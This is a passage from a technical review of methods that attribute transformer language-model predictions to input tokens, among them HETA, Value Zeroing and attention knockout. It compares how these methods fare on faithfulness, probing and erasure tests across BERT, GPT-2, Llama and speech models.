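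The start marker, which usually acts as an attention sink, cannot account for the whole gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP. In five example sentences for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the start marker. If the start marker were the only token keeping the subject from first place, the subject would still be among the top two. But ALTI-Logit placed it there in only 69 percent of sentences, compared with 88 percent for AttnLRP.

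Arras and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier agreement test by Ferrando and colleagues, which counted the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different one. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's MRR in GPT-2 small is 0.81 instead of about 0.60. This increase of about 0.21 is larger than the difference between ALTI-Logit and LRP.

Even a correct key may not show which words the model used, because it records only what grammar requires. In "Many people have", a model could choose the plural verb because of "many". Ferrando and colleagues left out two BLiMP subsets for this reason, but natural sentences also contain such cues. AttnLRP's high score in Llama is therefore strong evidence only if Llama mostly relies on the subject.

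### The objection from second-order effects

DePass fixes the attention weights and activations precisely in order to remove second-order effects. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, regard such effects as something an explanation should include. Their main target is methods that use first derivatives or assume that the model is locally linear. They give the example of a neuron that computes

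$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At (0, 0) the output and the gradient are both 0, so neither input gets any credit, even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1. Integrated gradients can fail in the same way if the whole path from the baseline lies in the flat region. The slope rule would give no credit either, since it divides an output of zero among the inputs.

HETA combines three quantities for each token $i$:

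$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a rollout of attention weights multiplied by the L1 norm of the projected value vectors. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target word's log-probability, using second derivatives. $I_i$ is the change in the model's output distribution when the token is masked. The main experiments set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. All three quantities are non-negative, so HETA cannot separate tokens that support a word from those that oppose it, and its scores are not shares of a logit.

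The example supports the criticism of gradients better than it supports using second derivatives instead. At (0, 0) all the second derivatives are zero too, so they would miss the inputs' contributions just as the gradient does. Smooth functions behave similarly. For $\log(1+e^z)$ at $z = -5$, the first derivative is 0.0067 and the second is 0.0066. Masking a token measures a finite change, but it requires no second derivatives.

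The curvature term also does not capture interactions between tokens. Pramanik and colleagues estimate it using only the second derivatives within each token's embedding. This omits the derivatives involving two tokens' embeddings, which are needed to capture the interaction when the tokens' effects multiply, such as when one opens a gate and the other supplies the value.

HETA was tested on four models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1 70B. It was far ahead of other methods on a soft version of comprehensiveness, which perturbs tokens according to their scores. On one dataset with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 10.3, compared with 1.68 for ReAgent, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and ReAgent 0.57. HETA's lead was sixfold on the soft measure but 5 percent on the deletion test,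 which suggests that much of the larger lead comes from how the soft measure treats the size and spread of the scores.

Another of their measures subtracts the score mass on an irrelevant passage from that on the relevant one. The total mass is 1 by definition, so the difference cannot exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. These values cannot be used until someone explains the discrepancy.

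Pramanik and colleagues tested second-order effects more directly with an ablation. They removed each of HETA's three quantities in turn and measured performance on six tasks, including fact-checking and finding the evidence for an answer. Removing the curvature term hurt performance on all six, but less than removing either of the others. On finding the evidence, the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 without curvature, 0.69 without masking and 0.64 without the rollout term. The curvature term may therefore help, but it is not the main source of HETA's performance. The comparisons with other methods leave out ALTI-Logit, AttnLRP and DePass, so they do not show that HETA improves on decompositions.

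### Model size, context length and cost

The studies differ greatly in scale:

| Study | Largest model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues (ALTI-Logit) | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Single sentences |
| Oh and Schuler | OPT-125M | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Arras and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Single sentences |
| Hong and colleagues (DePass) | Llama 3.1 70B | Short prompts |
| Pramanik and colleagues (HETA) | Llama 3.1 70B | Up to 2,048 tokens |

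DePass, like DecompX, stores a vector for every pair of tokens, so text length is more of an obstacle than model size. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors at one layer take up about 7 megabytes at 16-bit precision for a 20-token prompt, 69 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens, and about 270 terabytes for the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens. Causal attention saves roughly half of this memory, because no token contributes to earlier positions. Hong and colleagues suggest processing the vectors in groups, which saves memory but takes more time. Treating all the tokens of a sentence or document as a single source would also help, but would make the scores coarser.

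HETA avoids this storage but must compute second derivatives and run the model again with each token masked. For Llama 3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers. Processing 500 inputs of 2,048 tokens each took 1,180 seconds. They reduced this to 620 seconds by also simplifying the curvature calculation and dividing the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, but the windows can miss connections between distant parts of a text.

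LRP and AttnLRP scale better because they need only one forward and one backward pass for each word or pair of words. Arras and colleagues showed that both can be computed by changing a few operations and then multiplying ordinary gradients by the inputs. For AttnLRP, each product of two quantities passes back half the usual gradient, while the softmax keeps its ordinary gradient. This approach was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier implementation that calculated relevance explicitly at every layer. ALTI-Logit needs a second forward pass written for each architecture, and Arras and colleagues had to adapt it before it could run on Llama.

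## Removing a token's value vector or blocking attention to it

In an intervention, researchers change one thing inside the model, rerun the computation and measure how much the result changes. This avoids the need to divide the output of an ordinary run among the tokens, as a decomposition does, with a rule for every step that does not divide cleanly. Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Attention knockout stops a position from attending to the token, which increases the remaining weights. The two methods can give opposite results for the same token, and either can miss information that reaches the output by another route.

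### Value Zeroing step by step

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* defines the score for one layer at a time. To measure how much position $i$ depends on token $j$:

1. Run the model normally. Keep the layer's input vectors, its attention weights and its output $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of the layer. Leave the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.
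3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, normalizations and feed-forward network, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

The feed-forward network needs no splitting rule because it processes the complete vector with and without the intervention, and only the two results are compared. In the earlier example, a neuron that responds to praise receives 2 from "good" and −3 from "not", so it is off and the slope rule gives neither token any credit. If both parts arrive through attention, zeroing the value of "not" raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, which changes the layer's output. Zeroing the value of "good" leaves the neuron at 0. The scores therefore reflect what a token prevented, but they do not add up to the output.

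Euclidean distance and a distance based on rank correlation gave the same pattern as cosine distance, and so did normalizing the vectors first to reduce the effect of very large entries. The results probably changed little because the method compares each vector with an altered version of itself rather than with other tokens' vectors.

The method recomputes each layer once per token, so scoring a text of $n$ tokens in every layer takes about as much computation as $n$ extra runs of the model. This takes very little time for a sentence but a lot for a long document. Unlike DecompX, the method does not have to store a vector for every pair of tokens.

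### Zeroed values and rescaled weights

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To stop position $i$ from attending to token $j$, they add minus infinity to the attention score in every head before the softmax, as a decoder does to mask later tokens. Token $j$ then gets zero weight, and the softmax redistributes the weight it would have had among the other tokens.

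Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zeroing the first token's value leaves the other two with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Knockout rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25, so each counts 2.5 times as much as before. In general, if $\bar{y}_i$ is the head's output when it cannot read token $j$, then

$$\text{normal: } \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) + (1-\alpha_{i,j})\,\bar{y}_i \qquad \text{zeroed: } (1-\alpha_{i,j})\,\bar{y}_i \qquad \text{blocked: } \bar{y}_i$$

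Within one head, the zeroed and blocked outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length. The length matters once the model adds the heads together and joins the sum to the residual stream. Two cases with the same weights show how far apart the interventions can be:

| Transformed value vectors | Normal output | First value zeroed | First token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0) |
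| First is (0, 0), the others are (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the top row, the first token supplies most of the output, but the head could get the same vector from the other two tokens, so only zeroing changes the output. In the bottom row, the token supplies nothing but takes up attention weight, like an attention sink, so only knockout changes the output. Value Zeroing measures how much the output depends on what the token supplied, with the attention weights held fixed. Knockout shows what the output would have been if the position could not read the token.

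Geva and colleagues describe Value Zeroing as having the same blocking effect as their own method. In a head with a sink, that is nearly true of ordinary tokens but not of the sink itself. If the sink has an attention weight of 0.8, the subject of the sentence 0.15 and everything else 0.05, blocking the subject raises the sink's weight to 0.94 and everything else only to 0.06. Most of the freed weight goes to the sink, whose value vector is short, so the result is close to zeroing the subject's value.

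### What knockout found about factual recall

Geva and colleagues used knockout to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on 1,209 prompts and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on 1,199, all of which the models completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. They blocked attention in several neighboring layers at a time, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J.

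Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later.

Most of the information the model uses about the subject comes from the subject's final token. In GPT-2, blocking attention to every subject token except the final one usually did not lower the probability of the model's prediction, whereas leaving only an earlier subject token unblocked typically lowered it by 50 to 100 percent.

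To investigate what happens at that token, Geva and colleagues projected its vector onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. In GPT-2, setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward networks to zero cut the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30 percent.

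The upper attention blocks then appear to pick out the requested fact. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block at the last position. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2 percent. Geva and colleagues conclude that early feed-forward networks gather facts about the subject, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention then extracts the matching fact.

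The sizes of these effects partly depend on the first token, which usually acts as a sink. When the subject opens the prompt, blocking it also removes the sink. With the weights from the earlier example, that would raise the total weight on the other tokens from 0.05 to 1, a twentyfold increase unrelated to missing facts. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. Relation and subject information still arrived in the same order.

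The account may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward modules and found that in Qwen-based models, the early attention modules contribute more than the feed-forward networks to recall at the subject's last token.

### Three tests of Value Zeroing

The main evidence for Value Zeroing comes from 4,276 sentences in BLiMP in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the cue word "pictures" determines the form "do". A mask hides "do", and BERT has to prefer it to "does". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used half of the sentences for fine-tuning and the other half for all the tests. BERT chose the right form 96 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 99 percent after.

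The first test measures how much of the masked position's score goes to the cue word in each layer. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than any other context-mixing method, and results were similar in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Multiplying them by value norms helped a lot, but also including the residual connection and the first normalization in the calculation made the cue look almost irrelevant.

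That last result is weaker evidence about the decomposition than it seems. The residual vector belongs to the masked position, so a method that counts it gives most of the score to that position and leaves little for the cue. Value Zeroing leaves the residual vector in place and does not score it. The test also assumes that the cue's own position passes on the information, but some of it could travel through other tokens.

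The second test compares these cue scores with the results of probes, small classifiers trained to tell from the masked position's vector whether the missing word is singular or plural. If a layer uses the cue more, this should be easier to tell from its vector. The third test applies rollout to the scores for each layer and compares the result with blank-out scores, which measure the effect of erasing each word in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning.

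| Method | Probing, before | Probing, after | Blank-out, before | Blank-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Value norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI (without rollout for probing) | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The probing correlations are weak evidence. Each is calculated across BERT's 12 layers, too few to distinguish 0.65 from 0.52 with any confidence. The probes also did steadily better with depth, so the layer number alone would correlate perfectly with their performance. A vector can keep information from several layers earlier, whereas a context-mixing score should be high only in the layer where the information arrives. The test therefore penalizes gradient × input, which gives the cue high scores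 mainly in early layers and has a correlation of −0.96 before fine-tuning.

A better sign is that the probes for fine-tuned BERT improved suddenly at layers 4 and 9, where the cue scores were also higher.

The blank-out correlations come closer to testing faithfulness because they use the model's own predictions. Value Zeroing has the highest correlation, but it is only 0.31. This may be partly because only one word matters in most of these sentences, so the order of the rest is largely noise. In one example, the fine-tuned model had to choose a verb after "The pictures of some hat". Blanking "pictures" lowered the probability of the plural verb by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" as the main influence, while the gradient methods tended to highlight "hat".

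### Homophones in speech recognition

Many French words sound the same in the singular and the plural. A speech recognition model transcribing "les livres" (the books) must rely on "les" to produce "livres" rather than "livre". Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, used 1,000 such recordings to test Value Zeroing on speech. A spoken word covers about 19 of the model's audio vectors on average, so they zeroed all of a cue word's value vectors together and averaged the resulting change over the ambiguous word's vectors.

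They compared two kinds of model, both of which had transcribed the words correctly. XLSR-53 has only an encoder, and the spoken cue contributed strongly in its middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. Whisper also has a decoder, which writes the transcript token by token. In most layers of Whisper-medium's encoder, the spoken cue contributed hardly more than in a copy with random weights. The decoder relied instead on the cue it had already written.

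Mohebbi and colleagues checked this by changing the input. Silencing the cue in the recording greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the right word but barely affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they blanked out the written cue. This check supports the scores more strongly than the probing test on BERT does, because it doesn't use value vectors and the two architectures gave opposite results, as the scores had predicted. But the check doesn't favor Value Zeroing over norms, since the two methods largely agreed. Raw attention weights, by contrast, were nearly uniform.

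### Several cues for the same word

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, asked which cue a model uses when any of several would be enough. They used Wikipedia biographies in which the model has to predict the last pronoun. In one about the actor Ron Masak, the first name, the surname, "actor" and "He" are all cues for a later "his". The test set had 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six.

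Value Zeroing scores indicate that BERT built its vector for the missing pronoun mainly from the first cue, while GPT-2 relied mainly on the last. The pattern did not change when "he" or "she" replaced the name, so BERT relied on the first cue because it came first, not because it was a name.

Cosine distance measures how much a vector changed, but not whether the change affects the prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore added a second intervention. They switched every cue in each text to the opposite gender, ran the model on the changed text, and copied one token's value vectors from that run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the token matters, the probability of the original pronoun should fall. The results generally agreed with Value Zeroing, except for GPT-2 on texts whose only cues were a first name and a surname. There the first name mattered more, which makes sense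 because surnames rarely indicate gender.

GPT-2's preference for the last cue may partly reflect where it stores information. Each position in a decoder can draw on all earlier positions, so by the middle layers the vector at the last cue may also encode the gender of the earlier cues. Changing its value would then remove or reverse several cues at once, which can't happen at the first cue because no cues precede it. The result therefore supports conclusions about positions more safely than conclusions about the words at those positions.

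### Zero as an unnatural value

A trained model may never produce a zero value vector for a real token, so its reaction to one could reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of information. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its start token is a sink that receives heavy attention and has short value vectors. From 15 starting states, they changed that token in three ways and compared how far each change shifted the planned movements.

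| Change to the start token | Median shift in movements |
|---|---|
| Value set to zero | 0.238 |
| Attention blocked | 0.036 |
| Value replaced with one from another observation | 0.003 |

Zeroing the start token's value changed the movements about 80 times as much as replacing it with the value from another observation. The value is nearly the same for every observation, so it works like a fixed bias that replacement leaves almost unchanged.

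Despite the large shift it caused, zeroing the value raised the number of successes in simulated household tasks from 107 to 140 out of 250. A second run gave a smaller gain of 6 percentage points. Replacing the value left the total at 107. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the improvement, which they report for only one trained version of the model. The result still shows that a large shift after zeroing does not prove that a model needs the token.

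Replacing a token's values with those from another input, as Amirzadeh and colleagues did, avoids the unnatural zero but detects only what differs between the two inputs. A score near zero for the start token means that the token carries nothing specific to the observation, but the model may still need it. Replacement can also have a large effect. When Zheng and colleagues took the value directions of two of the planned movements from another observation, successes fell from 113 to 42 out of 250.

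This objection is weaker for most tokens. A token with an attention weight of 0.02 adds little to the sum, so zeroing its value vector leaves a result much like the vectors the model normally produces. Value Zeroing also changes only one layer and measures the effect at that layer's output, so no later layer processes the altered vector. The risk of producing an unusual vector is greatest for sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone left out of their main removal tests.

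### Backup routes and interactions

Removing one token at a time can make each of two redundant tokens look unimportant, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review. The same problem occurs between layers. Geva and colleagues warn that blocking attention in one layer does not remove information the position received in earlier layers, so they blocked attention in several layers at once.

In their experiments, blocking attention to the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 did not noticeably change the prediction, but blocking it across a wider window of layers did. A researcher who tested only single layers would have concluded that the last position does not need those words. Value Zeroing also scores one layer at a time, so low scores in every layer do not prove that a token is unimportant.

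Information also moves between positions. Geva and colleagues could block attention to most of a subject's tokens without damaging the prediction because those tokens' content had already reached the subject's final token. "Beats" can therefore still matter to the answer even though the last position no longer has to attend to it directly.

The obvious remedy is to remove tokens in groups, as Mohebbi and colleagues did with the audio vectors of a word. But a sentence of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so researchers need some prior idea of which tokens belong together. Removing a group also measures only the joint effect, without showing how to divide it among the tokens.

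### From one layer to the whole model

Value Zeroing gives a separate matrix for each layer. To get one score per input token, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combines the matrices using rollout, which multiplies them together. This loses the signs and directions that determine whether contributions cancel.

Rollout also loses information about magnitude because it treats each row as a set of proportions. If the distances for two tokens are 0.001 and 0.003 in one layer and 0.1 and 0.3 in another, both rows become 25 and 75 percent, even though the second layer mixed in far more context. The scores also leave out the residual connection. Zeroing a token's own value doesn't change its residual vector, so its score for itself covers only what it receives from itself through attention. The weak blank-out correlations may be partly due to rollout rather than to the scores for individual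 layers.

The effect on one layer's output also doesn't reliably predict the effect on the final result. In the robot model, blocking attention to the start token changed the attention output almost twice as much as zeroing its value did (5.67 against 2.96 on average), because the other tokens' weights grew. Yet blocking shifted the final movements much less than zeroing did. Zheng and colleagues did not establish how the later layers produced this reversal.

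Researchers can avoid rollout by measuring how the change affects the model's prediction. Geva and colleagues measured the probability of the answer, and Amirzadeh and colleagues the probability of the pronoun. Testing each layer separately this way takes more computation, because researchers have to recompute every layer from the change upward. A 12-layer model needs 78 layer computations per token instead of 12.

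Zeroing a token's values in all layers at once needs only one run per token. Cunningham and Cirone did this to groups of tokens to test other scores, but the intervention could also produce its own score. That score would still describe a position and not just the word that started there, since zeroing the values in the upper layers also removes information that lower layers have moved there from other tokens.

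## Where the validation tests agree and conflict

Most of these methods did well on the tests their inventors chose, but several did badly on tests chosen by others. GlobEnc agrees closely with gradients but does poorly when researchers erase the tokens it ranks highest. ALTI beats integrated gradients in one paper and trails it on two datasets in another. The task or the scoring rule probably explains some of these reversals, but others remain unexplained. Raw attention weights do badly on nearly all the tests.

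### What each test can show

Faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations differently, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. Researchers have mainly used six kinds of test on contribution scores, and each can mislead in a different way.

Agreement with gradients shows that two methods pick out similar tokens, which supports the method being tested only if the gradients are right. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that different versions of gradient scores often disagree. The correlation also depends on the choice of version and model. On SST-2, Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.14 between attention rollout and summed gradients in DistilBERT, while Modarressi and colleagues found −0.24 between rollout and gradient × input in BERT.

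Erasure tests use the model's own predictions, so they come closer to measuring faithfulness. But *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) warns that they may measure how well a model handles unnatural text instead of how informative the missing tokens were. This may have happened when Edin and colleagues tested GPT-2 for *Normalized AOPC*. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they replaced tokens with an end-of-sequence marker. Replacing the lowest-ranked tokens first did about as much damage as replacing the highest-ranked first.

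Some tests check methods against known cue words, but the model may rely on other words, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. One measure that Arras and colleagues used rewards a positive score for the verb's subject and zero or negative scores for all other tokens. In GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit was the best method at ranking the subject first, but it got 0.33 on this measure, lower than the 0.50 for random scores.

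Probing shows which layers hold a piece of information in readable form, but the information may have arrived several layers earlier. Human word alignments show whether a score matches a word to its translation, but the model may not have relied on that word.

The last test checks whether the scores sum to the output. Assigning the whole logit to the first token would pass, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that any method built to have this property passes trivially. The test is still useful for catching programming errors, but an ablation of DecompX shows that it has little to do with ranking tokens well. When Modarressi and colleagues dropped the biases, the scores no longer summed to the logit, yet AOPC rose slightly on three of four datasets (from 0.627 to 0.635 on SST-2) and fell on the fourth.

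### The results side by side

The table's results are for BERT-base, except those in the last column, which come from the German–English translation model. The first column gives the rank correlation with gradient × input on SST-2. The second gives comprehensiveness on SST-2, which Ferrando and colleagues measured by deleting tokens. The third gives AOPC on SST-2 and MNLI, which Modarressi and colleagues measured by masking tokens. The probing and blank-out columns give rank correlations after fine-tuning on grammatical agreement. Higher is better in every column except the last, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

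| Method | Gradient agreement | Deletion | Masking, SST-2 / MNLI | Probing | Blank-out | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.24 | 0.074 | – | 0.08 | −0.07 | 47.7 |
| Value norms | 0.44 | – | – | 0.56 | 0.14 | 41.4 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | 0.134 | – | 0.17 | −0.17 | 42.5 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | 0.307 / 0.498 | −0.12 | −0.09 | – |
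| ALTI | – | 0.317 | 0.416 / 0.515 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 38.8 |
| Gradient × input | – | 0.199 | 0.310 / 0.544 | −0.99 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.223 | 0.340 / 0.579 | −0.77 | – | – |
| Value Zeroing | – | – | – | 0.64 | 0.31 | – |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.627 / 0.703 | – | – | – |

Scores can be compared only within a column. For example, ALTI's 0.317 under deletion and 0.416 under masking are on different scales. Ferrando and colleagues deleted 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens, and their formula divides the sum of the five drops in probability by six. Deleting nothing causes no drop, so even a perfect ranking could score at most 4/6, or about 0.67.

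The model being explained also limits the score an explanation can get. *Normalized AOPC* gives an example with two linear models that each take a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all inputs are 1, each input's contribution is exactly its weight. Yet explanations that give these correct contributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer inputs. In tests on short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. Adjusting for these limits often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but had much less effect on how methods ranked within a model.

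### GlobEnc and the gradients it matches

GlobEnc agrees closely with gradient × input but scores poorly in the deletion test. These results are compatible because gradient × input does little better in that test. In the masking tests, GlobEnc also scored slightly below gradient × input on all four datasets, by at most 0.05. The agreement test could not show that gradient × input was a weak reference.

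A different gradient score could have made a better or worse reference for GlobEnc. When Arras and colleagues looked for the subject of a verb in BERT-base, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.72 for the length of the gradient but 0.32 for gradient × input. They summed the entries of gradient × input, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, whereas Modarressi and colleagues took the length of that vector. The 0.32 therefore does not apply directly to GlobEnc's reference, but it shows how much the choice of gradient score matters.

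Gradients and one-at-a-time erasure can also underestimate the same tokens, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines heads that attend to several tokens with similar value vectors. Blocking one of these tokens barely changes the output, and the paper proves that the gradient with respect to its attention score is then close to zero too, even if blocking all of the tokens together would change the output a lot.

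### ALTI and integrated gradients on sentence pairs

ALTI beat integrated gradients on comprehensiveness for every combination of model and dataset in the paper that introduced it. In the masking tests by Modarressi and colleagues, ALTI did better than integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain (0.469 against 0.445) but worse on MNLI (0.515 against 0.579) and QNLI (0.355 against 0.381).

Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens and computed integrated gradients in 100 steps, while Modarressi and colleagues masked tokens and used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps. ALTI outperformed integrated gradients on SST-2 under both procedures, so the difference in procedure alone does not reverse their order. Using fewer steps also makes integrated gradients less accurate, which should not improve its ranking.

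The reversal more likely comes from the task. In MNLI and QNLI, the model classifies how two texts are related, while all the datasets in the ALTI paper contain single texts. ALTI's lead over GlobEnc also shrinks on the paired tasks, from 0.109 on SST-2 to 0.017 on MNLI and 0.013 on QNLI.

Modarressi and colleagues suggest one reason why paired texts could be harder for ALTI. ALTI ignores the predicted class, so it can give a high score to words that support another class. In one MNLI example, the model predicts that the second sentence follows from the first, but ALTI and GlobEnc highlight "or bolted", which is evidence for a contradiction.

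This cannot be the whole explanation. DecompX without its classification head also doesn't take the class into account, yet it scores 0.591 on MNLI, slightly above integrated gradients, and ties with it on QNLI. Unlike ALTI, this version includes the feed-forward networks and carries vectors through the layers instead of using rollout. Adding the feed-forward networks to GlobEnc raised its MNLI score from 0.498 to 0.533, which is above ALTI's. Leaving these networks out may partly explain ALTI's lower scores, but neither paper tested ALTI with them included.

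Integrated gradients also seem to do better than DecompX on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, in the tests for *Normalized AOPC*. So does LIME, which masks many combinations of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. But on MNLI, which has the same kind of task, DecompX had beaten integrated gradients by 0.703 to 0.579.

This second reversal has two possible causes. Modarressi and colleagues reduced integrated gradients to lengths, which lose the sign, and signed scores do better on the masking test. Edin and colleagues computed integrated gradients and LIME with the same mask tokens they later used to erase words, which may have given these methods an advantage. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier evidence that erasure tests favor methods based on perturbing the input. No experiment has separated these causes, and the studies also used different models.

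### Residual connections and the cue word

In the gradient test on SST-2, adding the actual residual vector to value norms raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73. The same change made norms worse in the tests of Value Zeroing. For BERT before fine-tuning, it lowered the correlation with probing from 0.52 to −0.35 and with blank-out scores from 0.19 to 0.03.

The scoring rule explains at least part of the fall in the probing test, because counting the residual vector shifts some of the total score from the cue word to the masked position. Ranking the tokens instead of adding up their scores does not remove this effect. Average precision is 1 when the cue word ranks first, but drops to 0.5 if the masked position moves ahead of it, even if the other words keep their order.

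The cause of the fall in the blank-out test is less clear. Both studies used BERT-base and rollout, but they differed in the reference scores, the task and the position they explained, and nobody has changed these conditions one at a time. Modarressi and colleagues traced contributions to [CLS] in text classifiers, while the blank-out test traced them to a masked word in sentences where one other word determines the answer.

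The two studies do agree that adding the first normalization lowers the correlation and adding the second raises it. In the fine-tuned model, the blank-out correlation is −0.05 with the residual vector, −0.17 with the first normalization added, and −0.09 with both, as in GlobEnc. The gradient correlations on SST-2 follow the same pattern, with much larger differences. This supports the advice of Modarressi and colleagues to include both normalizations or neither. But even with both, the blank-out correlation is below the 0.14 for plain value norms.

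### Value Zeroing outside its own test

Value Zeroing had the highest blank-out correlation of the methods tested in the paper that introduced it. It did poorly when Modarressi and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and MNLI, masking several tokens at a time. They say the different setups may have contributed, since the original study asked models to fill in a masked word and theirs used fine-tuned classifiers. But they attribute the difference mainly to how the original study tested Value Zeroing across the whole model.

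They object to its use of rollout and to the blank-out scores. These scores come from removing one word at a time, so they can underrate redundant words, such as "great" and "amusing" in a film review. A method that correctly ranked those two words highest would then fail to match the blank-out scores used as the reference.

This is a strong objection to using blank-out scores for sentiment. It is weaker for the sentences in the original test, where a single word determines the right answer and there is little redundancy. The high correlation may therefore be sound for those sentences but a poor guide to performance on film reviews.

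The masking test is also biased. It handles redundant words better because it removes them together, but it favors scores that distinguish support for a class from opposition to it. Value Zeroing's distances cannot make this distinction. The available results do not show how much of Value Zeroing's poor performance comes from this limitation, from rollout, or from the change of task.

### Independent evaluations

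Researchers who weren't testing their own methods have mostly confirmed that DecompX does well on classifiers. Ferreira and colleagues checked the scores they had used to study training on human-marked words and found that ALTI and two versions of DecompX did best. They divided comprehensiveness by the drop in probability from erasing the whole text, which partly corrects for differences between models.

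Even the best method does not explain all models equally well. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues tested a BERT and a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB, on longer Yelp reviews. DecompX had the highest normalized comprehensiveness for both models, but scored 0.75 for BERT and only 0.44 for RoBERTa. The researchers suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that violate the assumptions of all the methods they tested, such as that words contribute independently.

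Shortcuts that a model has learned can be a better ground truth than grammar for testing attribution methods. If a classifier has learned to treat a certain actor's name as a sign of a good review, a faithful method should give that name a high score, even if this looks odd to people. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses attribution methods to detect such shortcuts and adds a new method, which first finds the attention heads whose output shifts the difference between the class logits. For each token, it then multiplies the attention weight by the effect that the token's vector would have on this difference after passing through the value and output matrices. This is close to projecting a contribution vector onto the difference between two classes, but it covers only the selected heads.

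Another way to check a method is to test whether its scores reflect a known mechanism, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that suppress a repeated name. All the methods that Chen and colleagues compared reflected this suppression to some degree, but this check can only test whether the scores move in the right direction, not whether they move by the right amount.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find the connections inside a model that produce a certain behavior. Edin, Christensen and colleagues used it to compare methods, including Information Flow Routes, on four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. They got the best overall results with a gradient method that corrects for the softmax moving weight between similar tokens. Because the benchmark evaluates connections between components, its results are only indirect evidence about token scores.

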